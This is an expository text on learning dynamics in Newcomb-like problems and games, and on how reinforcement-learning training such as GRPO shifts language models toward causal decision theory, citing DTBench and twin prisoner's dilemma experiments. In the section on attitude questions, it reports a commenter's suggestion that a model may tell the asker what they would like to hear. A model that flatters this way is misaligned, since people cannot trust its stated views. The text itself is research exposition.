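These results do not determine whether learning settles in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. Each move pays 0 if the learner always plays it, and the move that beats it would then pay 1, so the learner could in principle play all three with stable frequencies. The evidence against stable frequencies comes from the simulations.

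### What a designer can observe and change

A designer can look for this kind of feedback by comparing an action's average reward when the learner prefers it with its average reward when the learner is only exploring. A large difference suggests that the environment is responding to the policy. In an ordinary problem with one situation, the two averages should be equal apart from noise. They are close to 0 and 10 in the symmetric Death in Damascus, and close to 5 and 15 for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

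Recording the policy itself is also important, because averages can hide a cycle. Benaïm and colleagues showed that when players give more weight to recent experience, their beliefs cycle at a steady speed while their average play converges. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the average would be close to one third for each move, as if the players had settled on the equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues think this explains why average prices in some laboratory markets matched the equilibrium while prices rose and fell in cycles.

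The average can also be far from the equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues added a fourth option to a version of rock-paper-scissors with a loss of 3. At the only equilibrium, players choose the new option 85% of the time. Learning players abandon it almost completely and cycle among the other three.

When every observation has equal weight, the runs keep lengthening, and a long run can look like convergence. In the example with tenfold runs, a designer who stopped the learner near the end of the scissors run would see that it had played scissors in about 90% of all rounds. Plotting the policy against the logarithm of time makes the regular switching easier to see.

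If the ratifiable policy is a good one, the simplest change is to use a softmax learner and lower its temperature more slowly, or stop lowering it. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) simulated two softmax Q-learners playing ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where losses and wins are the same size. Their strategies spiralled inward to a resting point as long as at least one player kept exploring. Heavier losses require more randomness. In the loss-averse game, a softmax learner with accurate estimates returns to the even mixture after small departures only if the temperature stays above 1.5, and the resulting stable learner earns −3.

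Policy-gradient methods do not reliably solve the problem either. *NashDreamer* (2026) tested REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, on ordinary rock-paper-scissors with ten random seeds. REINFORCE always moved away from the equilibrium, even when it started there. Increasing the bonus for random behaviour from 0.0003 to 0.2 only slowed the divergence.

Forgetting can help players settle in some games. Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* shows that fictitious play can fail to converge even when the players only need to coordinate. Players who gradually forget the past and occasionally act at random eventually coordinate. In rock-paper-scissors with heavy losses, forgetting steadies the averages, but the players keep cycling.

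A designer could also run the learner for a while, then deploy a fixed policy that chooses each action with probability equal to its long-run frequency. In the symmetric Death in Damascus, this policy would raise the average reward from near 0 to 5. In the asymmetric version, it would change almost nothing, because the learner already goes to Aleppo nearly every time. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, an even mixture would lower the reward from near 0 to −3.

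Another option is to change what the learner optimizes. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, describe learning fixed policies in games with many situations and partly conflicting interests as an open problem, and study risk-averse players to obtain convergence guarantees. An agent that scores whole policies, like the one Aryal and colleagues built, also avoids the failure to settle if it knows how the environment responds.

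## How far the account fits trained language models

The learners described so far face one problem thousands of times, with a predictor that responds to what they have learned. A large language model, by contrast, first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of mostly human-written text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good answers to many kinds of task, such as solving a maths problem or repairing a program. Few of these tasks contain anything like a predictor.

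### Checking the assumptions

The convergence results of Bell and colleagues assume that a learner meets the same problem repeatedly. A language model rarely does, and the same trained weights produce all its answers. A learner with a table of estimates can learn to two-box in Newcomb's problem without changing what it does elsewhere. A language model's answer to Newcomb's problem may come from habits learned in other tasks or from human writing about the puzzle, and its reward in training may never have depended on that answer.

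The results separate CDT-like from EDT-like policies only if the rewards also respond to the policy. In text prediction they do not, because people wrote the text beforehand and the next word is the same whatever probability the model assigns to it. Most tasks with a checkable answer are similar. For example, whether a program passes its tests does not depend on what anyone expected the model to write. In such tasks, the strongly ratifiable policies are the optimal ones. When a model is trained together with copies of itself, the rewards do respond to the policy, because the copies follow the same policy and so change with it.

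The theorems also require accurate action values, but developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. The theorems do not apply to these methods as they stand, although the usual policy gradient also leads to two-boxing. A comment under the 2026 online post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows how this happens in GRPO, a common method for language models. The model answers the same prompt several times, and training reinforces each answer by the difference between its reward and the group's average.

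In the comment's version of Newcomb's problem, a policy that one-boxes with probability p earns 10p − 1 when it takes one box and 10p when it takes both. If p is 0.5 and half the answers in the group one-box, the rewards are 4 and 5. One-boxing then scores 0.5 below the average of 4.5 and two-boxing 0.5 above it, so training lowers p. The whole benefit of being likely to one-box is in the 10p term, which cancels out when the average is subtracted because every answer in the group receives it.

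Finally, the learner must keep exploring. A language model explores by sampling its answers, but nothing forces it to keep trying every action. Once all the answers in a group choose the same action, each answer's reward equals the group average, and training reinforces none of them. A model that always one-boxed could therefore keep one-boxing, just as a value-based learner can settle on a weakly ratifiable policy if it stops exploring.

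### When an overseer computes the reward

People and other models grade many of a language model's answers by reading them, without waiting to see what they lead to. Oesterheld (2019) analysed this kind of reward in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*. An approval-directed agent chooses the act it expects to earn the highest score from an overseer. If that score is the expected utility of the outcome, the agent uses a decision theory to maximize the score, and the overseer uses one to calculate it.

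Suppose the overseer knows that the agent did act a and has made an observation o. An evidential overseer gives the score

E[U | a, o]

and a causal overseer gives

E[U | do(a), o]

where do(a) means that someone set the act from outside, so that it provides no evidence about what came before.

In Newcomb's problem with the small payoffs and a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the result depends on what the overseer sees. If it sees how much the agent won, both formulas give that amount, so the overseer's theory makes no difference. An evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both, as usual.

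If the overseer sees only the act, an evidential overseer scores one-boxing at 9 and two-boxing at 6. A causal overseer that considers the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty scores them at 5 and 10. Because the act now causes the score, evidential and causal agents agree about how to maximize it, and the overseer's decision theory determines what they do.

| What the overseer sees | Agent | Choice with an evidential overseer | Choice with a causal overseer |
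|---|---|---|---|
| The winnings | Evidential | One box | One box |
| The winnings | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Only the act | Evidential | One box | Both boxes |
| Only the act | Causal | One box | Both boxes |

A causal overseer agrees that an agent who took one box has probably won 10, so the evidential score is the more accurate estimate of what the agent achieved. But giving that score rewards the agent for a choice the overseer considers irrational. Oesterheld suggests that the overseer might prefer the less accurate score, since its main aim is to make the agent choose well. He adds that designers who want the overseer to decide which choice is rational must have it assign the reward before it observes the results, which makes the reward less accurate and may slow learning.

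His analysis covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, but we can extend it to learning during training. The scores of 9 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing don't depend on the policy, so a learner that receives them faces an ordinary problem and learns to one-box. One-boxing is then ratifiable. This changes if the predictor tracks the policy and the overseer knows the policy's probability x of one-boxing. The act then gives the overseer no further evidence about the opaque box, so even an evidential overseer scores one-boxing at 10x and two-boxing at 5 + 10x. An overseer that kept good records of the model's past choices could therefore teach it to two-box, by the same reasoning as in the metatickle defence.

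Some language-model systems may resemble the evidential overseer. A comment on the online post *Language models can be utility maximising agents* suggests that if a model has learned to predict utility from observed actions, a procedure that picks the action with the highest predicted utility would be an EDT agent. Tests that check a program's output are closer to an overseer that sees the winnings.

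### Skill, stated preference and policy

A model's policy in a problem is separate from the decision theory it uses in its written reasoning, and from the theory it calls correct when asked. Training might change one without changing the others.

In 2024 Oesterheld and four co-authors published a dataset of questions about Newcomblike problems that tests capability separately from attitudes. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, the current version, DTBench, has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have an objectively correct answer, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model would recommend one-boxing. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions.

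*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an online post from early 2026, recounts the original finding that models that were better at decision theory, and at general tests of ability, were also more likely to one-box. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 has since answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, so misunderstanding the theories can't explain the strongest models' preferences. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, cited in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), again found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT.

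The convergence results concern rewards that respond to the policy, so this trend need not conflict with them. One of DTBench's developers, commenting on the Kimi post, took the trend as evidence that AI companies have not yet done much training with such rewards. Another possible explanation is that models learn CDT-like behaviour in training without coming to endorse CDT. The attitude scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

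Attitude questions can also measure something other than a preference between theories. One of them, quoted in the online discussion *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that a program will train an agent to behave as CDT recommends. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" four times out of four, which counts as a CDT answer, although someone who rejects CDT could easily say the same. A commenter on the Kimi post suggested more generally that a model may guess what the person asking would like to hear, and that people who bring up an obscure theory usually favour it.

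Unrelated training can also move the scores. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) made four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters more risk-averse by training each to respond as it would with a description of a risk-averse character in its prompt. Agreement with EDT then fell slightly on all four models, and agreement with CDT rose slightly on three, although the training included no reward from a Newcomblike problem. A shift toward CDT therefore does not by itself show that a model has been learning in an environment that responds to its policy.

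### Cooperation between similar models

Kundu and colleagues tested choices directly by giving nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They sampled ten answers for each decision. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six models went from always defecting at a score of 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 switched abruptly, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 changed over several steps. Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven answers out of ten, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. Each model gave only ten answers per score, so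 small differences between models mean little.

The written reasoning suggests that the models cooperated out of self-interest. Another model checked the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing one's own payoff was important at every score, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Arguments that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker and to defect because defecting gave a higher payoff whatever the other player chose, as a causal agent would.

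Kundu and colleagues defined a similarity equilibrium to describe this behaviour. In the two-player case, both players follow some strategy, and each assumes that if she switched, the other would switch with her with probability b and otherwise stay put. The strategy is an equilibrium if, under this assumption, neither player would gain by switching.

The small Newcomb payoffs, for example, can be read as a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 10. A player who considers defecting expects 5b + 15(1 − b) = 15 − 10b, so cooperation is stable when b is at least 1/2. If both defect, each gets 5, and a player who considers cooperating expects 10b, so defection is stable when b is at most 1/2. An evidential agent's choice in Newcomb's problem also changes when the gap is 1/2.

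When b is 0, the definition gives Nash equilibrium, which is the condition for a ratifiable policy when a learner plays against its own copy. When b is 1, it gives the strategy that is best if everyone follows it, which is that learner's optimal policy. Most of the tested models thus moved from the ratifiable choice toward the optimal one as the score rose. Kundu and colleagues proved that in a two-player game, an equilibrium payoff falls short of the best shared payoff by at most (1 − b) times the range of payoffs. With n players, the factor becomes 1 − b^(n−1), so the guarantee weakens as players are added. Cooperation was also harder to achieve in the experiments with more than two players.

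But the models were not simply calculating with the score. Gemini, Grok and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that represented random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the players' differences instead of their similarities.

None of these models received a reward or played a second round. Their answers show the policy each would start a repeated game with, but not where training would take it. The starting policy may matter if there are several ratifiable policies or little exploration. A high score in the prompt can lead a model to cooperate, but if developers then trained it on its own payoffs with GRPO, each update would still compare the two acts with the other player's behaviour held fixed.

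### Training a model against its copies

Kimi K2.6 was one of the models that cooperated at high similarity scores. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* trained it on games against another instance with the same weights and prompt. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 2 (10 in some versions).

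The 32 prompts had different stories. In one, two market stallholders can hold or slash their prices. In another, the players write haikus, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. Training used a version of GRPO. At each step the model answered every prompt 16 times, and each answer's reward was its average payoff against the other 15. Training converged after 70 steps, or about 36,000 answers.

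If the policy cooperates with probability p and a lone defector gains 2, cooperating is worth 2p − 1 on average and defecting 2p. Defecting is always worth 1 more, but the policy's average reward is p. As in Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy therefore has the lowest average reward. The model learned to defect, and its average reward fell. In sample answers to the market-stall prompt, the model held its price at steps 1 and 35 on the grounds that an identical model would do the same. At step 70 it slashed the price on the grounds that this was better whatever the other stall did.

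The change spread to abstract questions. The model became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The model said that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But when asked whether the forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it still answered "no" all 20 times. Its stated view therefore depended on the wording even after its policy had settled.

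Defection alone would not show that the model had given up EDT. An evidential agent that knows its own probability p of cooperating learns nothing about its copy from its choice, so it defects. Partial self-knowledge can also be enough to make it defect. If the agent thinks every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, cooperating raises its estimate of p to 2/3 and defecting lowers it to 1/3. The expected payoff is then 1/3 for cooperating and 2/3 for defecting, so it defects. If it instead knows that p is either 0 or 1, the expected payoff is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it cooperates. The model's answers to abstract questions are better evidence of whether the theory it favours has changed.

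This is the only one of these studies that shows where repeated, policy-dependent reward leads a language model, and its result agrees with the theory. However, it is one experiment on one model, with games designed to make the effect easy to produce. According to the post, companies are very unlikely to train models on games that mirror the dilemma so directly. Other training with several agents might have a similar effect, but the pressure toward CDT could be much weaker and noisier.

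Other training methods could also favour cooperation. Developers could reward each model with the total payoff of both players, as Meyer and colleagues did with their underwater robots. When a lone defector gains 2, cooperating adds 1 to the total whatever the copy does. A commenter on the post thinks AI companies probably use shared rewards when they train teams of agents. Developers could also make small random changes to the weights and favour the versions that earn most. Versions that cooperate more often would then meet more cooperative copies, so selection could favour cooperation in the same way as scoring whole policies does.

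The post also considers training a model to choose the policy that it would want all its copies to follow. In the original game, that policy is always to cooperate, so the model would never defect and training would have no defection to reinforce. But if a lone defector gained 4, the average reward would be 3p − 2p², which is highest when the model cooperates 75% of the time. The model would then defect in some answers, and training would reinforce those. If it could not randomize reliably by itself, it would gradually defect more often until it always did. The post suggests giving the model a tool that generates random numbers. Training can't change the numbers the tool produces, and as long as the model always follows them, it never produces the deviations that would earn more.
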